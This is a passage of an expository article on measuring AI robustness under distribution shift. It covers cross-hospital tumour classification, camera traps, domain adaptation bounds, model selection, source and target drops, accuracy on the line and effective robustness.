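# Cross-domain testing, stress testing and ensembles: measuring and improving the robustness of AI systems

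## What robustness means and why ordinary test scores do not measure it

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs or operating conditions differ from those in its training data. Engineers look for weaknesses by testing the system on data from new sources or under deliberately altered conditions. They often try to reduce errors by combining several models.

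A breast cancer classifier shows why such testing is necessary. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to decide whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contained tumour, as part of *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying changes of this sort. The slides came from five hospitals in the Netherlands. Three hospitals supplied the training images, about 302,000 patches cut from 30 slides. The researchers used images from the fourth to choose settings and kept the fifth for the final test because its slides looked the most distinctive. The networks averaged 93.2% accuracy on unseen patches from the three training hospitals, but 70.3% at the fifth hospital, where half the test patches contained tumour and random guessing would score 50%.

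Much of the accuracy lost at the fifth hospital came from the model's unfamiliarity with its slides, not from the slides being harder to read. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving one of the hospital's ten slides into the training data and testing on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which closed about half of the gap.

### The held-out test and its assumption

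The 93.2% is the kind of score developers usually report. They split their labelled data into two parts, then fit the model on the training set and score it on the test set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the holdout method. The hope is that the test set acts as a fresh sample. A model can memorise its training examples, so a high score on those is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones.

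The method assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and correct answer. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption matters. A model has no mechanism for telling causes from mere correlations, but it doesn't need one if the distribution stays the same, because every correlation in training then holds equally strongly in the test. Researchers call data from the training distribution in-distribution and data from any other distribution out-of-distribution. The difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift.

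Under this assumption, a large test set gives a good estimate of the true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the error rate on n test examples differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 independent examples, the chance of a difference greater than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. But the true rate in that formula is the rate under the distribution that the test set came from. Testing on a million more patches from the three training hospitals would give a more precise estimate of accuracy at those hospitals, but would not show how accurate the system is at the fifth.

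Even an in-distribution score requires a test set that was not in the model's training data. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) accepts that the holdout method is mathematically sound but argues that its premise is increasingly hard to justify for large models, because their training data include much of the internet and possibly the test questions. Such leakage is a separate cause of inflated scores. Keeping the test set secret would prevent it but would not solve the problem of the fifth hospital.

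### What a small error in one place implies elsewhere

Write P for the distribution behind the training data and Q for the one that the system meets in deployment. The expected error of a model f under P is the probability that it answers wrongly on a random case from P:

err(f, P) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P,

and err(f, Q) is the same quantity with Q in place of P. The held-out test estimates err(f, P). Users have to live with err(f, Q).

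A small error under P puts no limit on the error under an arbitrary Q. Suppose err(f, P) is 1%, and let W be the set of cases the model gets wrong, which has probability 1% under P. If Q draws only from W, the error under Q is 100%, even though every case in Q was possible, if rare, under P. Even if the model makes no errors under P, its error under Q can be 100%, because Q may contain inputs that P never produces or attach different answers to the same inputs.

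The error under Q is limited if Q can differ from P only by a limited amount. If no case is more than k times as probable under Q as under P, then W is also at most k times as probable, and err(f, Q) ≤ k · err(f, P). In the tumour study the average errors were 6.8% and 29.7%, so k must have been at least about 4.4. It was probably far larger, because a hospital with its own stain produces images that the other hospitals never produce.

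There is a more refined bound from the theory of domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model from a source distribution P to a target distribution Q. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) both present versions of it. In simplified form:

err(f, Q) ≤ err(f, P) + D + λ.

Here D is the largest amount by which the disagreement rate of any two candidate models can differ between P and Q, and λ is the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any single candidate achieves. Let g be the candidate with that smallest sum. Under Q, the error of f is at most the error of g plus the rate at which f and g disagree. That rate is at most D higher than their disagreement rate under P. Under P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most err(f, P) + err(g, P) of the time. Adding these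 up gives the bound.

The held-out test supplies the first term, and unlabelled images from the new hospital help to estimate D. But λ depends on the correct answers under Q, which a developer does not have before deployment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the corresponding impossibility result: two deployment problems can generate identical training data and still require different answers on some inputs, so no method that learns from the source alone can guarantee low error on both. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless the developer specifies which changes it covers.

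### Four kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input x and an answer y factors as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y), and it helps to identify which factor has changed.

Sometimes the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. This is called covariate shift. For example, laboratories stain tissue in different shades and scan it on different machines, but these differences do not affect which cells are cancerous. Koh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in data like theirs.

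Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while each class looks the same as before. For example, automatic wildlife cameras photograph different proportions of species depending on where they stand. A tumour classifier might catch 90% of tumour patches and wrongly flag 10% of normal ones. If half of all patches contain tumour, 90% of its flags are correct. If only 5% do, true flags make up 4.5% of all patches and false flags 9.5%, so only 32% of flags are correct, though overall accuracy is still 90%. Real slides are usually very unbalanced, but Koh and colleagues balanced their tumour data to equal halves at every hospital, so their drop to 70.3% includes none of this effect.

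The relation between input and answer may itself change, which is often called concept shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions recommender systems that are trained on users in the United States and then used in other countries, where preferences may differ widely. Two people in different countries with the same age and viewing history may want different films, and a model given only age and viewing history can't get both right. Unlabelled data help little here because the new inputs can look just like the training inputs.

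Finally, the mix of subgroups can change. Overall accuracy is the average of the subgroups' accuracies, weighted by each subgroup's share of the population. Koh and colleagues describe a classifier of land use in satellite images that was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa, which had far fewer training images. The same model would be about 53% accurate for a user with nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa, and about 35% accurate if those proportions were reversed.

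In practice, changes rarely come one at a time. A new hospital may bring a different scanner, older patients and a higher rate of cancer all at once.

### Spurious correlation

Some shifts reduce accuracy more than the visible change would suggest, usually because the model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. For example, if 95% of waterbirds in a photo collection appear in front of water and 95% of land birds in front of land, a model that looks only at the background scores 95%. It scores the same on held-out photos with the same proportions of backgrounds. Its score falls to 50% when each kind of bird appears equally often in front of water and land, and to 5% when the original pairing is reversed. The held-out score can't distinguish this model from one that learned to recognize beaks and feet.

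Hospitals leave a background of this kind on tissue slides. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 foundation models on data from 34 medical centres and found robustness deficits in all of them. These models are large networks that have learned general features from huge numbers of tissue images. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the hospital of origin could be identified from the models' internal features with 88–98% accuracy. BIFOLD also reports that one model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

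A model's ability to recognise the hospital causes diagnostic errors when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, but is otherwise harmless. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*. They used slides from two hospitals to build training sets of constant size, and strengthened the link between hospital and class in five steps. Cramér's V, a measure of association, ranged from 0 (no link) to 1 (each hospital supplies only one class). The test set always had V = 0, so any fall in accuracy reflected reliance on the hospital. Across six foundation models and four cancer datasets, accuracy generally fell as V rose. Averaged over the full range of V and the four datasets, accuracy was between 65% and 85%, depending on the model and on how the system combined patches into a prediction for the slide. A standard statistical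 correction for hospital effects made results worse in 34 of 48 configurations. The setting is artificial, with two hospitals and a controlled V, but it isolates the mechanism, unlike the drop at the fifth Dutch hospital.

Other results are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, which tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours, found that several still performed well when the stain or scanner changed, especially after training on a few slides with varied stains. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training to counter such differences raised a cross-hospital robustness score for every model it covers. These findings are compatible with the failures above, because a model may cope well with a new colour unless colour was correlated with the diagnosis during training.

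### Average, worst-group and worst-case performance

An average can also hide failures in the test data. Koh and colleagues trained a classifier to detect toxic online comments, and it was right 92.2% of the time overall. They also measured its accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments that mentioned particular demographic identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. In the worst of these groups, accuracy was 56.0%.

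Worst-group performance is the lowest score across a list of groups chosen in advance. The overall error is a weighted average of the group errors, so changing the mix of groups cannot raise it above the error of the worst one. This guarantee no longer holds if the groups themselves change or if the list omits a group that matters, and the estimate for a small group is noisy.

Worst-case performance is the lowest score over every change within some permitted set, such as all alterations of an image that change no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount. The score depends on the choice of set. With no restriction, any model that ever errs has a worst-case accuracy of 0%, as with the set W, and a very tight restriction may exclude changes that occur in a clinic.

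### Reliability and calibration

Reliability is a broader notion than robustness. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a reliable system as one that does a job dependably, with evidence to show it, for a length of time and under operating conditions that are specified in advance along with the job. They treat robustness as one component of reliability, alongside consistency, safety and the ability to recover from failure. A system can have one property without the other. A tumour classifier that works only with one hospital's scanner may serve that hospital reliably for years, while one that copes with every scanner in the country may still be unreliable because its software keeps crashing or because staff misread its output. Repeated use also makes a failure more likely. A system that succeeds on 99% of tasks, with independent failures, has only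 a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without one.

People who depend on a fallible system also need to know when to doubt it. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct in about 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. Calibration is distinct from accuracy. A model that gives every patient the average cancer rate as their personal risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for diagnosis. Like accuracy, calibration depends on the data distribution. If the hypothetical tumour classifier above assigns 90% confidence to each flag, it is well calibrated on flagged patches when half of all patches contain tumour. When only 5% contain tumour, its flags are right 32% of the time, but its stated confidence is still 90%.

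A held-out score is weak evidence about Q, so developers look for other evidence. A cross-domain test evaluates the system on data from a source kept out of training, such as another hospital, city or kind of text. A stress test deliberately changes the inputs or operating conditions to find where the system fails. Both measure the system without changing it. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one answer, in the hope that they make mistakes on different cases. This mainly changes the system, and the new system needs testing like any other.

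## How a test in a new domain is built

To build a cross-domain test, the developer must decide what counts as a source, which sources to keep out of training, how to pick the final model, what to measure and what to compare the score with. These decisions can change the measured performance drop by ten points or more on the same data.

### Defining the domains

Each example in *WILDS*, the collection that includes the Dutch tumour slides, has an input x, an answer y and a label d for its domain. Every domain has its own distribution P_d, and the training data are a mixture of them:

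P = Σ q_d · P_d,

where q_d is the share of domain d. In a cross-domain test, all the test examples come from domains whose share in training was zero.

For the tumour classifier, d is the hospital. In iWildCam, another dataset in the collection, d is a camera trap, a fixed outdoor camera triggered by heat or motion. The 203,029 photos come from 323 cameras in several countries, and a model has to sort them into 182 classes, which are animal species plus a class for empty frames. Cameras differ in background, lighting, angle, vegetation and mix of animals, so a model can do well on familiar cameras by relying on spurious correlations between species and background.

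A domain label is useful if it marks a boundary that the system will cross in use. The hospital that data comes from is a useful label, because developers usually collect data from a handful of hospitals and hope to deploy more widely. Koh and colleagues mention a less realistic test, training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and testing it at night. This is less realistic because any reasonable training set for a real detector would include night photos.

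The same data can contain many such boundaries. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) uses about 45,000 traffic scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, in which a model has to predict where road users will go next. A characterisation function describes each scene by some property, and a splitting function uses that description to decide which scenes to hold out. One split holds out the 15% of scenes with the largest number of road users that have no bearing on the self-driving car's behaviour. Another holds out the 15% with the highest score for safety relevance. A third converts each road map into a graph, groups similar graphs and holds out the most clearly separated groups. A random split serves as the control. Because all four splits use the same recordings, differences in camera equipment or labelling cannot explain the results.

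One of the models Navarro and colleagues tested, Wayformer, predicts several possible paths for each road user. With the random split, the closest of six predicted paths ended 2.31 metres from the true position on validation scenes and 2.33 metres on test scenes. With the split by irrelevant road users, this error rose by 21%, from 2.43 metres on validation scenes to 2.94 metres on test scenes. But the researchers also deleted the irrelevant road users from the held-out scenes, which ideally would not affect the predictions. The 21% rise therefore combines the effect of choosing unusual scenes with the effect of editing them.

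### Holding domains out

Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 camera traps to training, 32 to choosing settings and 48 to the final test. To get an in-distribution score, they also set aside photos that the training cameras had taken on other days. Camera traps shoot in bursts, so the researchers kept each burst together to prevent nearly identical frames from ending up in different sets.

The number of held-out domains matters more than the number of test examples. Suppose accuracy varies between hospitals with variance σ², and that testing on n independent patches in one hospital adds sampling variance τ²/n. If the test covers K hospitals chosen at random, the variance of the average score is

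σ²/K + τ²/(K·n).

Adding patches reduces only the second term. The final tumour test used 85,054 patches, but they all came from one hospital, so K was 1 and the first term was at its maximum.

Koh and colleagues report average accuracy of 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Part of the difference was by design, since the researchers had tuned the networks on the fourth hospital and chosen the fifth because it was unusual. Even so, a developer with access only to the fourth would have greatly overestimated the networks' accuracy at the fifth. Chance also played a part, as accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across ten networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds.

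When there are only a few domains, researchers often hold out each one in turn and train on the rest, which is called leave-one-domain-out testing. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, applied it to tropical, arid and temperate climate zones. They kept only the 16 kinds of object with at least 30 examples in every zone, so that a detector would not fail merely because a kind of object was missing from its training data. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and draws more accurate boxes around them.

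They compared training on one zone with training on two. The best of their six detectors, Grounding DINO, scored as follows on zones that were absent from its training:

| Held-out zone | One training zone | Two training zones |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tropical | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Arid | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Temperate | 7.1 | 9.3 |

All six detectors improved in all three zones. Two zones also supply more labelled objects than one, so some of the gain may come from more data rather than more varied data.

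Leave-one-domain-out testing uses scarce data well, but it evaluates a training method rather than a finished model. With three zones, it produces three models, each trained on a different pair. If a developer then trains a final model on all three zones, there is no unseen zone left to test it on.

### Choosing the model

Training produces many candidate models, because the developer tries different settings and can stop at different points. If the developer picks the model that does best in the test domain, that domain is no longer new. The usual alternative is to pick the model that does best on validation data from the training domains, but models with similar scores there can behave very differently in other domains.

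Koh and colleagues tried selecting networks on data from the training domains and on data from a separate new domain. For tumour detection, the new domain was a fourth hospital. Networks selected on data from the training hospitals averaged 98.7% accuracy at those hospitals and 65.8% at the fifth, a gap of 33 points. Those selected on data from the fourth hospital averaged 93.2% and 70.3%, a gap of 23 points. For the camera-trap images, the choice of method made little difference.

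This problem is central to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied methods for domain generalisation, which means learning from several domains to do well in an unseen one, and argued that such a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the model. A developer with no labelled data from the new domain can't use a method whose published results depended on such data.

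Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their testbed, DomainBed, to compare the methods under equal conditions on seven image datasets. Standard training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average error, matched the state of the art when they implemented it carefully. In the later conference version, they compared fourteen algorithms, and none beat standard training by more than one point on average.

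Koh and colleagues found much the same when they tried three specialised methods on more realistic data. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the statistics of the network's internal features, IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains, and Group DRO gives more weight to the domain with the highest current error. At the fifth hospital, their accuracy averaged 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, all below the 70.3% of standard training, though Group DRO's shortfall was small compared with the variation between runs. The clear exception was the classifier of toxic comments, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. The training data there already contained the weak group, so the method could give it more weight, which is impossible for a hospital absent from the training data.

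The two teams disagree about which validation data to use when selecting a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results in new domains with data from the training domains, whereas Koh and colleagues did as well or better with data from a separate new domain. Koh and colleagues suggest that the datasets may explain the difference. DomainBed has few domains, some as different as cartoons and photos, so success in one may be a poor guide to success in another. Most of Koh and colleagues' datasets have many more domains.

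In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a researcher can gain by looking at the test domain, using photos sorted by background. Average accuracy across three test domains was 74.3% when they selected settings on data from the training domains, and 75.5% when they selected settings separately for each test domain using its own answers. The gain of about 1.3 points is roughly as large as the biggest advantage any algorithm had over standard training in DomainBed, though on different data. When a single choice of settings had to serve all three test domains, the gain fell to 0.7 points. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained model in several domains. They also point out that a researcher can peek indirectly by following the official selection rule after using test results to narrow the range of settings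 to try.

### The score

The choice of measure can make a shift look mild or severe. On the camera-trap photos, ordinary accuracy fell only from 75.7% on familiar cameras to 71.6% on new ones. But about a third of the photos are empty and a few species are common, so a model can be accurate overall while failing on rare animals, which are often the ones conservationists most need to monitor. Koh and colleagues therefore relied on the macro F1 score. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of the class's photos that it finds. Macro F1, which averages these values with equal weight for every class, fell from 47.0 to 31.0.

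These results come from image networks of around 2020. They do not measure how often a new domain lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues deliberately kept datasets with large drops and left out others. One omitted dataset contained driving scenes, and classifiers that listed the objects in each picture showed no substantial drop across changes in weather, time and location. Koh and colleagues also ask researchers to report scores from both familiar and new domains, because the two often rise together across models.

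### The reference

A fall from one domain to another has at least two possible causes. The model may have learned things that do not carry over, or the second domain may simply be harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separated these causes for language tasks by using two references. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, ST the score of the same model on the target domain, and TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target. Then

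source drop = SS − ST,

target drop = TT − ST.

Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90% on A and 75% on B, while a model trained on B scores 78% on B. The source drop is 15 points, and the target drop is 3 points, which is all that training on B would recover. The other 12 points are the difference between 90% and 78%, so most of the fall comes from B being harder.

The opposite can happen when the new domain is easier. If the model scored 90% on A and 91% on B, but a model trained on B would score 97% there, the developer would see a one-point improvement and miss a six-point loss.

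The comparison is fair only if both models have similar amounts of training data. If the B model learned from only a few hundred examples, its low score would make the target drop look too small. Calderon and colleagues therefore gave every domain within a task the same number of training examples. They covered seven tasks, 18 models and more than 14,000 shifts, mostly between topics, such as from book reviews to kitchen appliance reviews. The losses depended heavily on the task. For a large version of the language model DeBERTa, average scores fell from 74.5 to 74.1 on answering questions about Wikipedia articles, but from 72.0 to 50.2 on identifying opinions about particular features of a product or service.

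When every domain serves equally often as source and target, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because the same in-domain scores enter both averages. For a single pair of domains, the two drops can differ greatly. For models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, differences in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in source drop but only 6% of the variation in target drop. Calderon and colleagues conclude that studies that report only source drops on deliberately hard test sets overstate the lack of robustness. The target drop can also be larger than the source drop. In sentiment analysis, the worst target drop for models trained on the task averaged 17 points, against 13 for the worst source drop.

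Koh and colleagues found large differences in performance with little or no target drop in data on police stops in New York. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Performance varied widely between racial groups and between locations, and training models specifically on the worst-served groups or places did not reduce these differences. The researchers concluded that distribution shift was not the cause and that the records for some groups were probably noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

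A developer rarely has enough labelled data from the target domain to compute TT. Koh and colleagues instead added one slide from the fifth hospital to the training data, which takes less labelled data. They used no such substitute for the camera traps, because randomly assigning so many cameras should make the two groups about equally difficult.

The two drops help with different decisions. From a small target drop, a developer can infer that collecting data from B is unlikely to help much, but users in B still get 75%.

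Navarro and colleagues compare each model with two references. The quality score compares the model's errors with those of a naive predictor that ignores the map and all other road users. The stability score compares them with the errors of a copy of the model trained and tested on the random split. Both scores use ratios of the reference's error to the model's, so higher is better and 1 means equal to the reference. In the split by irrelevant road users, the naive predictor had a higher stability score than Wayformer (0.954 against 0.917), although its end points were more than 11 metres off. It lost little accuracy because it was already inaccurate on the random split. Wayformer's predictions were much better, with a quality score of 3.1.

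Combined scores can also mislead. In the same split, the position errors of a model called MTR rose by more than 20% on the held-out scenes, yet its stability was 0.991, which suggests almost perfect robustness. The average counts a 39% fall in its collision rate as an improvement, but the rate may have fallen because the researchers had deleted road users that MTR might have hit. Without the collision rate, the published figures give a stability of about 0.93.

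### When pretraining has already covered the new domain

All of this assumes that the developer knows what data the model was trained on. Most current models are pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on data for the task, so a domain that is missing from the fine-tuning data may still have been in the pretraining data.

Yu and colleagues tested for this with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos. They compared fine-tuning the whole network on the training domains with adjusting only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Fine-tuning makes fuller use of the training domains and would normally do better. But when the test domain was real photos of household and office objects, fine-tuning gave 75.7% accuracy and adjusting the last layer gave 79.7%. When the test domain was sketches, which look much less like ImageNet photos,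 fine-tuning gave 77.1% and adjusting the last layer gave 45.9%. Much of the success on photos therefore seems to have come from ImageNet rather than from the training domains.

Fine-tuning can also damage good general features, which would produce the same ranking on photos even if the pretraining images had no special resemblance to the test domain. Yu and colleagues have some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. When they switched to networks pretrained without category labels, the advantage of adjusting only the last layer disappeared. They recommend comparing algorithms using such networks or training from scratch. Pretraining without labels reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the network still learns from the pretraining images.

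Pretraining on web data makes the overlap larger and harder to trace. The web contains photos, sketches, satellite images and published medical datasets, including the Dutch tumour slides. A model might have seen the test images with their answers, the images alone, or only other images from the same hospital. The first case invalidates even an ordinary held-out test. In the last case, the model has already seen the domain, though not the test images. Its score may still be a fair guide to how it will do at that hospital, but is poor evidence of how it will do at a hospital whose slides have never been online.

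If a company does not disclose its training data, outsiders cannot tell which of these cases applies. Calderon and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4. Instead of fine-tuning it, they put four worked examples in its prompt and treated the domain of those examples as the source. In sentiment analysis, GPT-4 scored 95.2 with examples from the test domain and 94.7 with examples from another, while the best fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 to 91.7. Calderon and colleagues think GPT-4 probably lost less because a few examples, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, influence it less than fine-tuning does. But GPT-4's training data may also have contained a great many product reviews, possibly including the public ones in the test. The experiment therefore measures how much the choice of examples matters, but it can't show whether the model performs well on a kind of text that was absent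 from its training data.

For such a model, an evaluator can use data created after its training ended, or unpublished private data. The model is then unlikely to have memorised the answers, but the data may still not come from a new domain, because a kitchen-appliance review written this year looks much like one from ten years ago. The evaluator can measure accuracy on the new data, but cannot measure a source drop in the original sense, because that requires a score on the training distribution, which only the company can identify.

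## What accuracy in one domain predicts about another

Labelled data from a new domain is expensive, so developers would like to predict a model's accuracy there from its held-out score. Real models are often much more predictable than domain adaptation theory guarantees. The theory's bounds only limit how far apart the two scores can be, so two models with the same held-out score could score anywhere within that limit in the new domain.

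### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern image networks. They trained each model on one distribution, tested it on held-out data from that distribution and on data from another, and plotted the two scores as a point. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern that researchers now call accuracy on the line.

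| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | Photos collected again by a similar procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original test photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet photos | Photos collected again by a similar procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
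| Computer-rendered objects | Renderings with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap photos, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photos, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. Even when R² is high, models typically lose accuracy on the new data, but their ID accuracy predicts the size of the loss. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training photos moved it along the same line.

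The line is straightest when both axes use the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a). Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(a) is the value with a fraction a of the area under the bell curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where a one-point gain can halve the error rate. It also removes the ceiling at 100%, which a straight line through raw accuracies would eventually hit.

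Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, whose inputs scatter around the points μ and −μ with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so the probit of its accuracy is simply the ratio of signal to noise along θ. In the new domain, let the class centre be αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and let the standard deviation be γσ. Substituting these values gives

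Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖.

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second term depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction of the shift. With d input dimensions, the cosine of that angle is typically around 1/√d, so for large d the second term almost vanishes and every classifier lies near the same line. This holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. If Δ points against the features that the models rely on, the second term can be large and negative.

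### Where the line is weak

On the Dutch tumour slides, Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) accuracy and accuracy at the unseen hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at that hospital. The variation remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

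One possible reason is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered versions of a few photos. This made OOD scores more variable, much more than doing the same to the training set did.

Some artificial corruptions also broke the pattern. When the researchers added random noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 test photos, R² was only 0.44. Natural photos vary much more in some directions than in others, and this noise changes those proportions. Noise that varied across directions in the same proportions as the photos gave an R² of 0.93, as the mathematical model would suggest.

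Pretraining sometimes moves models to a different line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch for CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but not for camera-trap photos. Miller and colleagues also applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without any fine-tuning. Nothing in these networks' training favoured the original test photos over the newly collected ones, and their accuracies on the two sets were closer together than usual, though still somewhat lower on the new photos. The usual drop therefore seems to come partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from the new photos being harder for current networks, although people do about equally well on both sets.

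### Effective robustness

A new training method may raise OOD accuracy only because it raises accuracy everywhere. Effective robustness, a measure that Miller and colleagues take from an earlier paper led by Rohan Taori, subtracts this general improvement:

effective robustness of f = acc_OOD(f) − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) + b),

where a and b are the slope and offset of the line through ordinary models. Suppose a is 0.8 and b is −0.5. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, and the line predicts an OOD accuracy of Φ(0.525), or 70%. If the model scores 75%, its effective robustness is 5 points.

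A model with 95% ID and 79% OOD accuracy would lie on the same line, so its effective robustness would be zero, but it would still serve users in the new domain better than the model that scored 75%. Effective robustness helps researchers judge whether a method does more than improve ordinary accuracy, but it is a poor way to choose which model to deploy.

Effective robustness can increase even when a model gets worse. Miller and colleagues point out that a model on the line moves above it if some of its answers are replaced with random guesses. If a ten-class model has 90% ID and 70% OOD accuracy, replacing half of its answers this way lowers them to 50% and 40%. The line predicts only 31% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of 9 points. This is another reason to report both ID and OOD accuracy.

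The measure also depends on which models the line is fitted to. A model pretrained on the web may score highly only because its pretraining data covered the new domain.

### When better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

Where the line holds, a developer can choose the model with the best held-out score and expect it to be the best in the new domain too. Some shifts show no line, so Miller and colleagues reject the view that ordinary progress in accuracy solves distribution shift. A developer with no labelled data from the new domain will also find it hard to tell whether the line holds there, though a similar pattern in how often models agree with one another can help.

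The relation can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced reversals by combining incorrect training labels with features that do not determine the answer. In one experiment, networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below five. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour correlated with the label, then changed some of the labels at random. They trained each network until it fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and tested it on correctly labelled digits whose colours were less informative. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

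The same pattern appeared with satellite images in which the type of site was correlated with the region of the world. Across more than 400 networks, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together when the labels were clean. When the researchers corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and the networks fitted all the wrong labels, the correlation became negative. It stayed positive, though weaker, for networks that had not fitted every wrong label, for example because their training stopped early.

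To fit a wrong label, a network must use features other than those that determine the right answer. Sanyal and colleagues call features unrelated to the task "nuisance features". Each may have a small weight and do little harm on familiar data, but a shift in the data can move many of them at once. Suppose a linear classifier gives a case a score of +5, where any positive score means the correct class. It puts a weight of 0.1 on each nuisance feature, and the shift moves each of them by one unit in the harmful direction. With 20 nuisance features, the score falls to +3, which is still correct, but with 100 it falls to −5, which is wrong.

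If the shift also has a random component, independent for each feature, these components partly cancel. Their combined size grows only with the square root of the number of features, while the systematic push grows in proportion to the number of features. Sanyal and colleagues use this to prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of an error approaches 1 as the classifier relies on more nuisance features. One condition is that the shift pushes against the classifier's weights on average. Miller and colleagues ruled this out by making the direction of the shift random.

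More training data does not always improve out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In a simulation with linear models, larger training sets always raised in-distribution (ID) accuracy, but they lowered OOD accuracy when some of the labels were wrong. At a constant error rate, a larger set contains more wrong labels to memorise.

These experiments show that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. The researchers created both the wrong labels and the strong spurious correlations, and the satellite experiment used far more label noise than a carefully labelled dataset should contain. On these image datasets, the relation reversed only when label noise and spurious correlations occurred together.

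### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

It is puzzling that the line is so common if models often rely on spurious correlations. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) explain this by arguing that most commonly used test domains do not change the spurious correlations enough to hurt a model that relies on them.

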